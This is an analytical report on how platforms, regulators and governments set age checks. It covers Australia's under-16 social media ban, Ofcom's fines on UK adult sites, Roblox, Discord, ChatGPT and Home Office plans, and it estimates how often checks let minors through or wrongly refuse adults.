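Software that often errs can cause only a small share of underage accounts if platforms seldom use it. But if every platform had put all its users through one face check without a buffer, more than half of 13- to 15-year-olds would have passed at the trial's error rates. Errors in age estimation might then have replaced missing checks as the main reason 14- and 15-year-olds had accounts. The survey therefore shows that platforms weren't using the available software widely, but not that the software would have been good enough if they had.

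Only 8.5% of the children with accounts reported opening a new one after a removal. This cause overlaps with missing checks, because a removed child can easily return if the sign-up page accepts any birth date. A check at sign-up would therefore reduce both. Returns may also have become more common since April, as platforms have removed more accounts and given more children a reason to open new ones.

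### Whether incentives explain the missing checks

Rob Nicholls, a researcher at the University of Sydney, argues that the gaps came from "rational commercial behaviour" and were "not accidental". Biometric Update's *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules says eSafety* quotes him citing poor reporting pathways and repeated attempts at facial checks.

A platform has a financial reason to check few people. A check at sign-up costs money and drives away some new users, many of whom are old enough to join. Removing children who have declared their age costs much less and gives the platform a large number of removals to report to the regulator. A platform that relies on slow age inference also keeps underage users, and any advertising revenue they bring, until the software flags them.

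But the lack of a sign-up check doesn't prove this motive by itself. eSafety told platforms in its guidance to avoid unreasonably locking out people aged 16 or over, and the law limits how far platforms can insist on government documents. A company acting in good faith might have chosen inference to spare adult users a check, then found that it worked slowly.

Some other practices are harder to explain this way. Allowing a child ten or more attempts does little for adults, who should rarely need that many, and a block that expires within hours doesn't protect anyone's privacy. The most telling example is that some platforms asked for more proof from a parent who reported a child as under 16 than from a parent who vouched that a child was 16 or over. A platform would have little reason for that difference if it were only trying to get ages right, but it would have one if it were trying to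 avoid losing accounts.

The incentive explanation doesn't fit every platform, since some logged out all their Australian users even though this would annoy adults. The ten platforms also differ in size and in how many children they attract, and eSafety didn't name the ones responsible for each practice, so it would be unfair to assume that all ten behaved alike.

Meta's main complaint is that platforms, lacking a common system, are inconsistent in how they remove teenagers. It wants phone operating systems or app stores to establish a user's age once and pass the result to every app. Meta argues that this would be more effective and better for privacy than having each platform verify age separately. A shared signal would also stop strict platforms from losing users to lax ones. It would move much of the cost of checking, and perhaps some of the blame for errors, to Apple and Google.

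Apple already had a version of this system. It offers developers an age range for the device's user, which a parent can confirm when setting up a teenager's phone. In March, eSafety criticised platforms that had campaigned for years for app stores to do more but had not adopted such signals. eSafety named no company, but the description fits Meta, which announced only on 9 November that it had begun using Apple's signal in Australia. Meta points out that the signal remains optional for both app stores and developers, which limits how many children it can identify but doesn't explain Meta's delay in using it.

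If incentives matter, platforms should also check more people when enforcement becomes more likely. Consistent with this, Meta's removals sped up after June, while eSafety was investigating it and the government was planning tougher laws. Better software could equally explain the change. Figures from platforms that eSafety isn't investigating would help separate the two explanations.

### Penalties, lawsuits and the High Court

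On 31 March 2026 eSafety named the five platforms it was investigating (*Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*). It hoped to decide on enforcement in at least some cases by mid-year. In June the government announced it was considering stronger laws, after evidence that children were still on the platforms (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*).

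The maximum penalty has since more than doubled, from A$49.5 million to A$109.2 million (about US$76 million). eSafety can now demand documents from platforms and question their current and former employees. These details come from 凤凰网's *澳大利亚准备起诉脸书、TikTok等五大平台，指控其违反未成年人社交媒体禁令* (2026), a Chinese news report on an interview that the communications minister, Anika Wells, gave to Bloomberg. The new maximum raises the expected cost of doing too little, but unlike the UK's, it doesn't grow with a company's revenue, so it is the smallest burden for the largest platforms. It may not apply to what platforms did before it came into force.

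In the same interview, published in October, Wells expected legal action over all five platforms. Some headlines mention four defendants and others five, depending on whether they count Facebook and Instagram separately. Hutchinson (2026), in *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*, describes a government plan to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, would bring the case in the Federal Court. Stanciuc (2026), in *Social media ban*, quotes Wells saying that the commissioner was using the new powers "to prepare her case", so in October the lawsuit was still a plan.

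Inman Grant will need to prove more than the presence of under-16s, because eSafety accepts that judging "reasonable steps" means examining a platform's systems as a whole. Evidence that a platform never asked new users for proof of age, or let children retry a check ten times, therefore matters more in court than the survey's 42.1%. A platform that checked every user with weak software might have a better defence than one that checked very few with good software, even if both had the same number of children.

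Meta faces a separate class action in Australia over alleged harm to children, filed within days of the minister's interview, according to *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* (de Guzman, 2026). The case concerns the effects of social media, not the accuracy of age checks.

The law is under challenge in the High Court, where seven judges heard two cases on 3 and 4 November. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group based in Sydney, argues that the law infringes the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Two 15-year-olds joined its case as plaintiffs but withdrew over concerns that they could be liable for legal costs if it failed. One of them, Noah Jones, has since turned 16, so the rule no longer applies to him.

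Reddit brought the second case, on privacy as well as political expression grounds, and argues that it doesn't belong in the same category as the other platforms, McGuirk reports. A lawyer for the government defended the law as a modest and justified limit on political expression, according to The Straits Times. If the court struck down the whole law, the planned penalty cases would probably fail. If it ruled only that the law doesn't cover Reddit, eSafety could still pursue the five platforms under investigation, since Reddit isn't one of them.

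## How adult sites, games, chatbots and governments set their checks

Australian platforms have to close the account of anyone they judge to be under 16, so they can lose a customer if they misjudge an older user. An adult site takes a similar risk when it turns a visitor away. The operator of a game or chatbot can instead keep a user whose age is in doubt and switch off some features, and a government department deciding an asylum claim has no customers to lose. If these operators follow their incentives, they should treat doubtful cases differently from one another, even when they use similar software.

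### Adult sites in the UK

UK law has required age checks on sites where users upload pornography since 25 July 2025. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had them, up from 41 the previous August, according to Ofcom. Ten others blocked visitors from the UK, and 26 still showed pornography to anyone.

Ofcom also demanded detailed answers from 19 unnamed pornography services. All of them offered a choice of methods. Face estimation made up 68% of the checks that visitors completed between July and November 2025. Mobile network checks and age estimation from an email address made up 12% each, though only two services offered the mobile check and only five offered the email check. At one provider that didn't offer face estimation, visitors chose the email check 55% of the time.

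Some services changed their methods to lose fewer visitors. Twelve of the 19 offered digital identity services, which accounted for only 2% of completed checks. One provider dropped them after a week because the process was "long" and visitors were giving up. Three services started with a wider range of methods and kept the ones that worked for their users.

Nearly all the services that used face estimation set a challenge age. The two exceptions each used several suppliers, including one that had no challenge age. One service called this a "no threshold model", and the other said that supplier used several layers of AI instead. Ofcom replied that an operator without a challenge age must show that its alternative prevents false passes equally well.

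The most common challenge age is 21, rather than the 25 Ofcom gave as an example. This counts against the prediction that operators would settle on the regulator's example. Many seem to have used the freedom in Ofcom's guidance to refuse fewer adults. But 21 is also familiar from British shops, and Ofcom doesn't report why services chose it.

Sites also decide how much a visitor sees before the check. Of the 19 services, 42% showed a blank page, 37% showed clear images that were not supposed to be pornographic, and 21% showed blurred images. Ofcom considers the blank page safest, because the other designs work only if the site sorts its own images correctly. Sites probably show previews because they give visitors a reason to finish the check, though this is an inference. In January 2026 Ofcom criticised a fourth design, in which a video plays until just before any nudity. By April none of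 the 19 used it, so public criticism may have been enough to change this practice without a fine.

Completed checks peaked in August 2025 and then declined, probably because many services remember the result. This spares adults a new check at each visit but also makes a false pass last longer. For hardcore pornography, by contrast, German law requires secure authentication each time a person enters, as Lueks and colleagues explain.

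### What Ofcom has fined sites for

Ofcom began to investigate adult sites within days of the July 2025 deadline. These are some of the fines that followed.

| Date | Provider | Fine for age-check failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | AVS Group | £1,000,000 |
| February 2026 | Kick Online Entertainment | £800,000 |
| February 2026 | 8579 LLC | £1,350,000 |
| May 2026 | Youngtek Solutions | £500,000 |
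| June 2026 | First Time Videos | £80,000 |
| July 2026 | Provider of fapello.com | £600,000 |
| September 2026 | Another pornography provider | £700,000 |
| November 2026 | Provider of Porntrex | £250,000 |

Six of the eight also received fines of £30,000 to £100,000 for failing to answer Ofcom's questions properly. The November figure comes from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks internet regulation. CaraComp's *Age Verification Laws* (2026) reports that a recent set of fines on four providers totalled £875,000.

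Seven of these eight fines were for having no age checks. Ofcom issued the other in December 2025 to AVS Group, which runs 18 sites, because its checks were not robust. None of the eight was for a measured false-pass rate that was too high. Operators can learn from these fines that they need a credible check, but not how many 17-year-olds it may let through. This fits the prediction that such enforcement would produce many more checks, but not necessarily stricter ones.

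In May 2026 Ofcom fined Youngtek Solutions for having no age checks on its four sites from 25 July to 22 September 2025. The fine works out at about £8,300 a day. Ofcom had begun investigating Youngtek and four other companies in September 2025, less than two weeks before the failure ended. The investigation therefore seems to have prompted the company to add checks months before it was fined, although it may already have been preparing them.

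AVS Group took longer, adding checks to all 18 sites only after Ofcom's decision, which included daily penalties that would run until it complied or a time limit was reached. It had not paid the fixed fines by their deadline, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance*. A fixed fine for past conduct gives a company no reason to change now, especially if it doubts that anyone can collect the money, but a daily penalty does because complying stops the bill from growing.

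Ofcom takes a service's size and turnover into account when it sets a fine, as it explained when it fined First Time Videos £80,000 in June 2026. The largest fine in the table went to 8579 LLC, which Ofcom had prioritised, along with Kick Online Entertainment, because of their user numbers. Antoniou (2026), in *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement*, describes Ofcom's approach as "portfolio-level" enforcement, which looks at all of a company's sites. Otherwise, a company could put a check on its best-known site and leave the others open.

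How Ofcom chooses its targets gives small sites a reason to delay adding checks. MLex's *Five UK porn platforms under investigation over new age assurance rules* (2025) reports that the five companies in the September 2025 investigations stood out partly because their user numbers had risen significantly since the deadline. Ofcom's traffic data cover about 21,000 adult sites, so most can expect to go unnoticed while they stay small. Among the 200 or so most popular pornography sites, about 90% of those with high traffic before the deadline had checks by April 2026, compared with 25% or fewer of those with low traffic.

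Another explanation for that gap, from Ofcom, is that small sites may be unable to afford the checks or withstand the loss of visitors. Both explanations are about incentives, but they call for different remedies. Cheaper checks would help a site that can't afford them, but wouldn't influence one that expects not to be caught. Enforcement is also slow. Ofcom opened its investigation of Porntrex on 19 November 2025 and fined the provider a year later.

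### Whether users move to sites without checks

Visits to popular pornography sites fell sharply as soon as checks began, while the use of software to bypass the restrictions surged, according to The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks*. Visitors moving to sites without checks can explain only part of the fall. Someone using a VPN looks like a visitor from another country. Other people may watch less. The Independent cites a charity's survey in which 47% of people who use pornography said they had cut down since the rules came in, though people may overstate this. Some of the lost visitors must also be the children the law was meant to stop.

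There is better evidence that at least some users moved to sites without checks. Ofcom found that some of these sites gained in popularity while sites with checks lost traffic, but it doesn't estimate how many of the lost visitors went to the sites without checks.

Ofcom tracked the devices of a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds between October 2025 and March 2026 (*Children’s passive online measurement pornography services report*). About 8% of the children visited a pornography site. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks, and 87% of their visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which Ofcom takes as a sign that checks deter them. But 47% of the pornography sites the panel visited had no check.

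The short visits are fairly convincing evidence that the checks turn children away, since a child who meets a check and leaves would make a short visit. But the study began after the law took effect, so it can't show how much visits fell. It also covers children only up to age 14, which leaves out the 16- and 17-year-olds who probably account for most false passes.

Dating apps provide some evidence about that older group. In December 2025 around one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds spent time on dating services that had age checks, and Ofcom concluded that the checks had made little difference to older teenagers. Dating services have since begun to add challenge ages and liveness detection. Under the theory, we would expect this contrast with pornography sites if checks work well on young children and badly on teenagers near the age limit. But the comparison is imperfect because the two studies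 used different panels and the services may have used different settings.

Competitors without age checks also affect the sites that do check. In the model of a profit-seeking operator, refusing an adult costs more when a larger share of refused adults leave. More of them leave when another site with similar videos is one search away, which gives the operator more reason to choose a low challenge age and the least demanding methods. Enforcement against sites without checks could therefore reduce false passes on sites that have them, and search engines could help too. Ofcom announced in its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) that Google and Bing had agreed to explore ways of making unprotected pornography sites harder to find.

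### Sites that leave instead

An operator can avoid the cost of checks and the risk of fines by blocking a whole country. This keeps out everyone there, adults as well as children, unless they use a VPN. The provider of fapello.com blocked the UK after Ofcom investigated it. The provider that Ofcom fined in September 2026 introduced checks and also blocked the UK.

The best-known withdrawal is by Aylo, Pornhub's parent company. 404 Media's *UK iPhone and iPad Users Can Watch Porn Again* describes how its policy changed. Aylo first complied with the UK rules by asking visitors for a credit card, an identity document or other proof of age. On 2 February 2026 it blocked everyone in the UK who had not already passed a check. In May it reopened to people using iPhones and iPads, after Apple began asking UK users to confirm that they were adults. Visitors using Windows computers and Android phones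 still couldn't get in, even if they were adults.

Apple accepts a credit card, a passport, a driving licence or one of several proof-of-age cards. It turns on web filters for children and for adults who haven't confirmed their age. This can affect Aylo's competitors, because a filter on the phone can also block sites that have no checks of their own.

Aylo's stated reason is that checks by individual sites fail because they drive people to sites that ignore the law. In November 2025 it had written to Apple, Google and Microsoft to ask for checks on devices. Its return supports the claim that it objected to the method rather than to keeping children out. But relying on Apple's check also saves Aylo money, because Apple pays for it, and users don't have to show a pornography company anything. In many US states Aylo blocks access and directs visitors to contact their representatives, so withdrawal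 is also a way to put pressure on lawmakers. We can't tell from the public record how much each motive mattered.

Apple's signal can be wrong even if Apple has correctly established its customer's age, because it describes the person who set up the phone and a child may be using it. Biometric Update's *Pornhub returns to UK, but only for iOS users* reports that the Age Verification Providers Association objected that the signal was not enough. The objection may still be valid, but the association's members would lose business if phones took over their work.

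Aylo remained legally responsible for age checks even though Apple carried them out. *Pornhub reopens UK access via Apple age checks* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that when Aylo announced its return, Ofcom repeated that platforms, not device makers, are responsible for keeping children out. In September 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Aylo because it was concerned that Aylo might not have tested the new process enough before launching it, according to InternetUA's *У Британії розпочали розслідування щодо Pornhub через перевірку віку* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the regulator's statement. The investigation doesn't cover how Apple checks ages. Ofcom had not accused Aylo of a particular false-pass rate, and Aylo may have made its own rate harder to measure by relying on another company's signal.

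### Roblox and Discord

On an adult site, mistaking a child for an adult is a safety problem, while the opposite mistake is an inconvenience. On Roblox, a gaming platform with many young children, both mistakes can be safety problems.

Roblox announced in November 2025 that users would have to pass an age check before chatting. It uses face estimation from Persona, which also supplies OpenAI, and sorts people into six bands: under 9, 9 to 12, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, 18 to 20, and 21 or over. Users can generally chat with people in their own band and in neighbouring ones. The software can therefore put an adult among children by estimating a 19-year-old's age as 15, or a child among adults by making the opposite error.

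The age bands are narrow compared with the software's errors. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and average 1.5 years in size, which is about Persona's result in the Australian trial. Then 51% of people aged fifteen and a half would be placed in the correct band, 13 to 15. Another 30% would be placed in the band for 16 and 17, 9% would be classed as adults and 9% as under 13. The real figures could be worse, because Persona's software tended to overestimate teenagers' ages in that trial.

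A buffer can't solve this problem, because moving the boundaries makes one kind of dangerous mistake rarer and the other more common. In the example, subtracting two years from every estimate would cut the share of these 15-year-olds classed as adults from 9% to 0.8%, but it would raise the share of people aged eighteen and a half classed as under 16 from 9% to 40%.

A child who wants more freedom may also try to look older to the software, and an adult who wants to reach children may try to look younger. Liveness detection stops both from using a photograph, but not from having someone else take the check. A parent who takes the check for a young child, perhaps to save time, will put the child among adults.

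Roblox lets users correct a wrong result with an identity document or through a parent. It also watches for behaviour that doesn't fit the estimated age, and can then ask for a new check. This monitoring is valuable because users who benefit from being in the wrong age band have no reason to appeal, but it would catch only those whose behaviour reveals the error.

Discord, a chat service that first became popular with gamers, has an easier problem because it mainly separates adults from teenagers. Since July 2025, it has asked UK users to prove they are adults with a face scan or an identity document before they can see sensitive material. In February 2026, it announced that it would extend this approach worldwide by giving everyone teenage settings until it had reason to think they were adults. People with these settings can still talk to friends but can't open channels for adults. Discord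 expected to recognise most adults from their account data without asking them for anything.

Many users protested against the change, some of them because of an earlier leak of identity documents, and Discord postponed it to the second half of 2026. Discord seems to lose little by refusing an adult, since most of the service still works for them. But such a restriction can still damage users' goodwill, particularly if the only way to lift it is to hand over a document.

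### Chatbots, and the choice between restricting and closing

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. The system infers whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the hours it is used and the user's stated age. If OpenAI isn't confident about the user's age, it applies the teenage version, which restricts sexual and violent role play, among other things. Adults can have these restrictions removed by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona.

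Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, requires its users to be adults. In December 2025 it said that it flags signs that a user is a minor and closes the account only after confirming those signs. OpenAI, by contrast, restricts users who might be minors without waiting for confirmation.

The model of the operator's costs explains why such a difference is reasonable. Let p be the probability that a user is a minor, k what the operator expects to lose by leaving a minor alone, and ℓ what it loses by acting against an adult. It pays to act if p · k is greater than (1 − p) · ℓ, which is the same as

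p > ℓ ÷ (k + ℓ).

As an invented example, suppose k is $10. If restricting some features costs the operator $0.50 for each adult affected, it should restrict them whenever the chance that the user is a minor exceeds about 5%. If closing the account costs $20 for each adult affected, it should do so only when that chance exceeds 67%. The gap is wider in practice, because closing a real minor's account also loses any revenue from it, while restricting features keeps the user.

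The same reasoning helps explain why some Australian platforms, which had to close any underage accounts they found, let inference software run for months before it flagged an account.

Defaulting to the restricted version can affect more adults than minors. If 50 of a service's 1,000 users are under 18, and its software catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 10% of the adults, 45 minors and 95 adults are restricted. A service might accept this if the restriction is mild and easy to lift, but closing 95 adult accounts to remove 45 minors would be much harder to defend.

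The selfie check that lets users leave ChatGPT's teenage version can also wrongly pass minors. In the Australian trial, Persona's software passed 53% of 17-year-olds at a limit of 18 with no buffer. If ChatGPT's age prediction caught 80% of 17-year-olds, and they all then took a selfie check with that error rate, only about 38% of all 17-year-olds would remain in the teenage version. OpenAI may well use a buffer, which would improve the result, but it doesn't appear to have published one.

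OpenAI gives safety as its reason for using the teenage version when it is unsure of a user's age. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2025 that the company would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. Three weeks earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued OpenAI. It seems likely that the lawsuit made the company more concerned about mistaking a minor for an adult, but this is an inference. A company that cared more about teenagers than about annoying some adults would have chosen the same rule even without the lawsuit.

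### The Home Office and asylum seekers

The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, plans to use facial age estimation on asylum seekers who claim to be children but have no reliable documents. In July 2025 the government told Parliament that this was likely to be the most cost-effective option and that it hoped to start using the technology in 2026 if testing went well.

If officials mistake a child for an adult, the child loses the care of a local council and may be detained or have to share a room with adult strangers. If they mistake an adult for a child, the adult may live and study among children, and costs the state more to support. An adult can gain by seeming younger, which is the reverse of the incentive on an adult site.

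A private operator may lose customers it treats badly, but asylum seekers can't choose another authority to replace the Home Office. The child bears most of the harm when the Home Office mistakes a child for an adult, while the ministry bears the cost and the political criticism when adults pass as children. On these incentives alone, the ministry would probably set its challenge age too low. The courts reduce this incentive because a child can challenge a decision and may win damages for unlawful detention, but only if somebody helps the child bring a case.

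Under existing policy, officials should treat someone who claims to be a child as an adult only if the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest that they are significantly over 18. Otherwise, officials should give them the benefit of the doubt until social workers have assessed them. "Significantly over 18" is already a buffer, but software would turn it into a number, and the Home Office doesn't appear to have published one.

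That number would strongly affect both the errors and the savings. In the Home Office tests that Lighthouse Reports obtained, the best software on average estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18, so a cut-off at 18 would probably class more than half of them as adults. The NIST results for regula-000 suggest that a challenge age of 25 would class about 2% of 17-year-olds as adults but send 88% of 20-year-olds on to social workers, so the ministry would save much less money.

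The algorithms in NIST's tests performed very differently on boys born in East Africa, so the choice of software may matter as much as the challenge age. Many young people who claim asylum in Britain come from Sudan and Eritrea, so an average over all nationalities would be a poor guide to how many of them officials would misjudge.

An estimate could also protect some children. Officials already judge age by looking at people, and they make mistakes too. If the software supported a child's claim to be under 18, it could stop an officer from treating the child as an adult, depending on the rule for disagreements. Fewer children would be wrongly classed as adults if the officer and the software both had to class a person as an adult than if the officer decided alone, but more would be if either judgment were enough.

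### Operators don't publish their error rates

None of these operators appears to publish how often its live checks let a minor through or refuse an adult. They don't publish much about their settings either.

| Operator | Main method | Published challenge age | Doubtful users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK adult sites | Face estimation | 21 is the most common, but Ofcom withholds names | Another method, or no entry |
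| Pornhub in the UK | Apple's signal for new users | None, as the check uses documents or cards | No entry |
| Roblox | Face estimation | None found; six age bands | Document, parent or new check |
| Discord | Inference, face estimation or document | None found | Teenage version |
| ChatGPT | Inference | None found | Teenage version |
| Home Office | Face estimation (planned) | None found | Assessment by social workers under existing policy |

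Ofcom's data on how many people pass is the nearest thing to live results. On average, the pornography services in its sample judged 65% of the people who completed a check to be adults or above the challenge age. The figure ranged from 44% to 96% across services. By method, it was 40% for credit cards, 58% for face estimation, 73% for identity documents and 96% for bank records.

A pass rate alone is not enough to judge whether an age check is strict or lax. Suppose two sites each check 1,000 people and pass 650, a rate of 65%. If 50 of the people checked at the first site were underage and it stopped them all, it refused 300 of 950 adults, or 32%. If 300 were underage at the second site and 50 of them got in, it let through 17% of the minors and refused 14% of the adults.

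The differences between methods are just as ambiguous, because they may reflect who chooses each method. Someone who chooses a check against bank records probably has a bank account and expects to pass, while a 15-year-old with no documents may try a face check first. The figures also leave out people who gave up before finishing a check, so they don't measure how many adults a site lost.

Without error rates, outsiders can't tell whether an operator's software suits its challenge age, though they can see which methods it offers and what it does with doubtful users. They also can't check whether operators with more to lose from false passes have fewer of them, which would be the most direct test of the theory, or whether one group of children gets in more often than another. Ofcom could find out more because it can demand information from operators and knows which answers came from which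 site, but it too would need test users of known age to measure false passes.

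## Evidence on people wrongly refused

Operators don't publish their error rates, so the evidence on adults wrongly refused in live use is indirect. Most of it comes from Ofcom, which has collected pass rates and a few appeal figures and surveyed people who use pornography. The rest comes from campaigners, Discord's statements, and the theft of documents that Discord users had submitted to dispute decisions about their age.

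### How many people fail a check

Between July and November 2025, the 32 services in Ofcom's sample judged an average of 57.8% of the people who completed a check to be adults or above the challenge age. The other 42.2% included children, adults who looked too young, and adults whose document or card the system didn't accept. Ofcom could not tell how many of the people refused then passed another check.

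The average was 65% for pornography services, 70% for dating services, and 83% for social media services that check age before showing adult material. The overall figure of 57.8% is lower than all three. One likely reason is that the breakdown leaves out social media services that rely on age inference, where many people take a check only because software has already flagged them as possible children.

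Figures from pornography services are easier to interpret because every new visitor has to take a check. On average, 35% of people who completed a check did not pass. How many of these people were adults depends on how many minors tried. The table assumes that the checks stopped 98% of minors.

| Share of people checked who were underage | Implied share of adults refused |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 32% |
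| 10% | 28% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 30% | 8% |

In NIST's test, regula-000 refused 12.6% of adults at a challenge age of 25. Live checks on pornography sites would match that rate only if about 26% of the people checked were underage. That seems high, so live checks probably refuse a larger share of adults than regula-000 did in the test. Adult visitors to these sites may be younger than the adults in NIST's test, their selfies may be worse, and some chose a method other than a face scan. If the checks stopped fewer than 98% of minors, the implied share of adults refused would be even higher.

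This is only a rough estimate, because Ofcom's sample isn't representative and pass rates varied widely between services.

### Appeals and complaints

Upheld appeals should be a more direct measure, since a person who wins an appeal was probably refused by mistake. But only six of the 32 services told Ofcom how many appeals they had upheld. Fifteen services described an appeal through customer support or a manual review, and fifteen let people try a different method. Two only let people retry the method they had just failed.

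Even complete appeal figures would leave out most errors. Suppose a site wrongly refuses 10,000 adults, of whom 200 appeal and 150 win. The 75% success rate suggests a serious problem, but the successful appeals account for only 1.5% of the adults wrongly refused. A site could also lower its number of successful appeals by making the appeal form hard to find.

The campaign group Fight for the Future also collects complaints. In *ONLINE ID CHECKS = SURVEILLANCE AND CENSORSHIP*, it invites people to describe their experience of age checks on Discord and elsewhere, and says it may use their stories to campaign against the checks. People with bad experiences are the most likely to respond, so these stories can show how checks fail but not how often.

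The group also overstates the restriction when it says that Discord has locked critical functions for anyone unable or unwilling to provide an identity document, a face scan or financial information. In September 2026 Discord began placing users in age groups based on account signals, such as how old the account is and which servers the user has joined. Adults it doesn't recognise as adults can still talk to friends, and some can prove their age through the Apple or Google app store.

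Discord has a reason to play the problem down, because it postponed the launch after protests. It says that more than 90% of users won't have to confirm their age, which leaves up to 100,000 in every million who might. The figure isn't an accuracy rate, and an adult wrongly placed in the teenage group may not notice the error if they never try to open an adult channel. Discord also says its signals are as accurate as biometric methods can be, but that means little without a number, because the accuracy of face software varies so much.

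### People who give up

Ofcom's pass rates cover only completed checks, so they leave out everyone who closed the page halfway through. The clearest report of abandonment is from the pornography provider that dropped digital identity services after a week because users were leaving. Ofcom gives no abandonment rate for that provider, and one can't be calculated from the fall in traffic at sites with checks, because adults who gave up account for only part of that fall.

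Surveys can reach some of the people who left. Ofcom's *Proving age to access online pornography* (2026) describes a survey that YouGov ran for Ofcom in September 2025 and again in February 2026. It covered UK internet users aged 16 and over who say they have viewed pornography online. YouGov asked what stopped them from completing checks and why some had stopped watching. The sample includes people who don't plan to watch again, whom a survey of a site's current users would miss.

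The survey also includes 16- and 17-year-olds, who are supposed to fail the checks, so their answers about barriers need to be separated from those of adults before the survey can be used to study wrongful refusals. Three-quarters of the sample are men, to match the usual visitors to adult sites. Ofcom has an interest in the result because it wrote the guidance that the checks follow.

Eight in ten respondents said they would be uncomfortable using a credit card check to view pornography. Among current users who had completed a check, 58% had used face estimation and 28% had matched a photo ID. Many people are therefore willing to show a document, but these figures exclude anyone who didn't complete a check. The survey suggests that a service whose only fallback is a credit card would lose many refused adults, although people don't always act on the discomfort they report.

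### Who is likely to stay excluded

The adults refused by face checks with a buffer are mostly young. In the figures from Hanaoka and colleagues, ages 18 to 20 are three of the 54 adult ages, or 5.6%, but account for about 41% of regula-000's refusals at a challenge age of 25.

Other methods are also likely to fail young adults. An 18-year-old has only just become old enough for a credit card and may not have one. A mobile network check may not recognise her as an adult if a parent holds the phone contract. Age estimation from an email address relies on where the address has been used before, and hers may have a short history. The options can also depend on the device. Pornhub reopened in the UK only to iPhone and iPad users, and Discord's methods vary by device and region.

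Offering many methods may therefore help less than it seems to. Suppose a site offers three fallback checks and each one fails 30% of refused adults. Only 2.7% of those adults would fail all three if the failures were independent, but 30% would if the same people failed each time. The figure for a real site will usually be between the two, and is probably closer to 30% for 18-year-olds than for older adults.

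Some older people are also at risk of being wrongly refused even if they own a passport, including those who have no camera and those whose disability makes a liveness test difficult.

A worked example for the UK gives an idea of scale. According to VPNLab's report of an Ofcom estimate, 94% of people aged 16 and over have photo ID. The example assumes that:

- the site uses regula-000 with a challenge age of 25, and the software performs as it did in NIST's test;
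- photo ID is the only fallback, and it works for every adult who uses it;
- 6% of adults of every age have no photo ID;
- 20% of refused adults who have photo ID leave instead of showing it.

The last figure is invented, because no operator has published a real one. The table gives the results for every 1,000 adults who take the face check.

| True age | Refused by the face check | Excluded without photo ID | Have photo ID but leave | Total excluded |
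| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 960 | 58 | 180 | 238 |
| 19 | 924 | 55 | 174 | 229 |
| 20 | 880 | 53 | 165 | 218 |
| All ages, 18 to 71 | 126 | 8 | 24 | 31 |

(The last row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.)

About 3% of all adults stay excluded, but almost a quarter of 18-year-olds do. The rate for 18-year-olds may be higher still, because about 9% of 16- and 17-year-olds have neither a passport nor a driving licence. If the same were true at 18, the rate would rise from 238 to 261 per 1,000.

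Most of the excluded adults in this example own a document. Document holders outnumber those without one whenever more than about 6% of refused holders walk away. The estimate for all adults is therefore much more sensitive to the invented share who walk away than to the national share who have no document. If nobody walked away, about 8 in every 1,000 adults would stay excluded, and if half did, 67 would. Replacing the British 6% without a document with the 9% of US adults who have no valid driving licence would only raise the total from 31 to 34.

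Lowering the challenge age to 22 would cut the total from 31 to 17 but would cause more false passes. Without any change to the face check, adding a fallback that needed no document would cut the total to about 16 if half of the excluded adults could and would use it.

### The privacy cost of a second check

A face check can work without identifying the user. A second check with an identity document usually reveals a name and an exact date of birth, and a driving licence often adds a home address. If a person reviews the document, someone also has to store the image until the review.

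In October 2025, Discord's users learned that an intruder had got into the systems of 5CA, a contractor that helped run its customer support, and had tried to extort a ransom (Discord, *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service*, 2025). Discord identified about 70,000 users worldwide whose photos of government IDs the intruder may have obtained. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages.

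The intruder may also have taken names, usernames, email addresses, IP addresses and messages to support staff. For some users, the stolen data included their purchase history and the last four digits of a payment card. Discord says passwords and full card numbers were not involved. But a thief who has a photo of someone's licence along with their email address and username can link a pseudonymous account to a real person.

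The number of photos is in dispute. SecurityWeek reported that the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million. Discord told The Record that the hackers' figures were wrong and were part of the attempt to extort money. The hackers had a reason to overstate the number to put pressure on Discord to pay, and Discord had a reason to understate it to protect its reputation. Discord did at least have to defend its figure of 70,000 to data protection authorities.

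Responsibility is disputed too. According to Proton, which sells privacy software, 5CA denied handling government documents for Discord and denied that anyone had hacked its systems, but accepted that human error might have played a part.

The victims had asked Discord to reconsider a decision about their age, though Fortune (2026) describes them more broadly as people who had complied with its age-verification requirements. An adult whom the automated check had accepted would normally have had no reason to send the support team a document, so the risk fell mostly on people who had used the remedy for a wrong decision.

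The 70,000 is also one of the few public figures on age appeals. It shows that tens of thousands of people sent in an identity document to dispute an age decision. It isn't a count of false refusals, because some of those people may have been minors and others may have been disputing a closed account rather than a failed face scan. Discord doesn't say how many of them won.

Larger collections of documents have leaked since. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, describes a breach at an identity-verification company that exposed 153 million scans of driving licences. Hackers could watch new scans arrive for more than a year. His conclusion that no age verification is safe goes further than the evidence, because he treats age checks and other identity checks as the same thing, and the breach mainly shows the danger of storing scans. A supplier that deletes a document within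 seconds leaves much less to steal, though users cannot easily confirm the deletion.

Some newer methods reveal less about the user. When a Discord user chooses a credit card check, the payment company Stripe confirms that the card belongs to an adult and keeps the last four digits, but neither Discord nor its age-check supplier sees the card details. With the Apple and Google options, Discord receives only an age range. Lueks and colleagues explain that, under European Commission guidelines, a platform choosing between equally effective methods has to use the least intrusive one.

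A leak can also increase final exclusion even if the software stays the same, because more refused adults will decide that a website isn't worth the risk. In the UK example, if the share of document holders who leave rose from 20% to 30% after a leak, the number of excluded adults would rise from 31 to 43 per 1,000.

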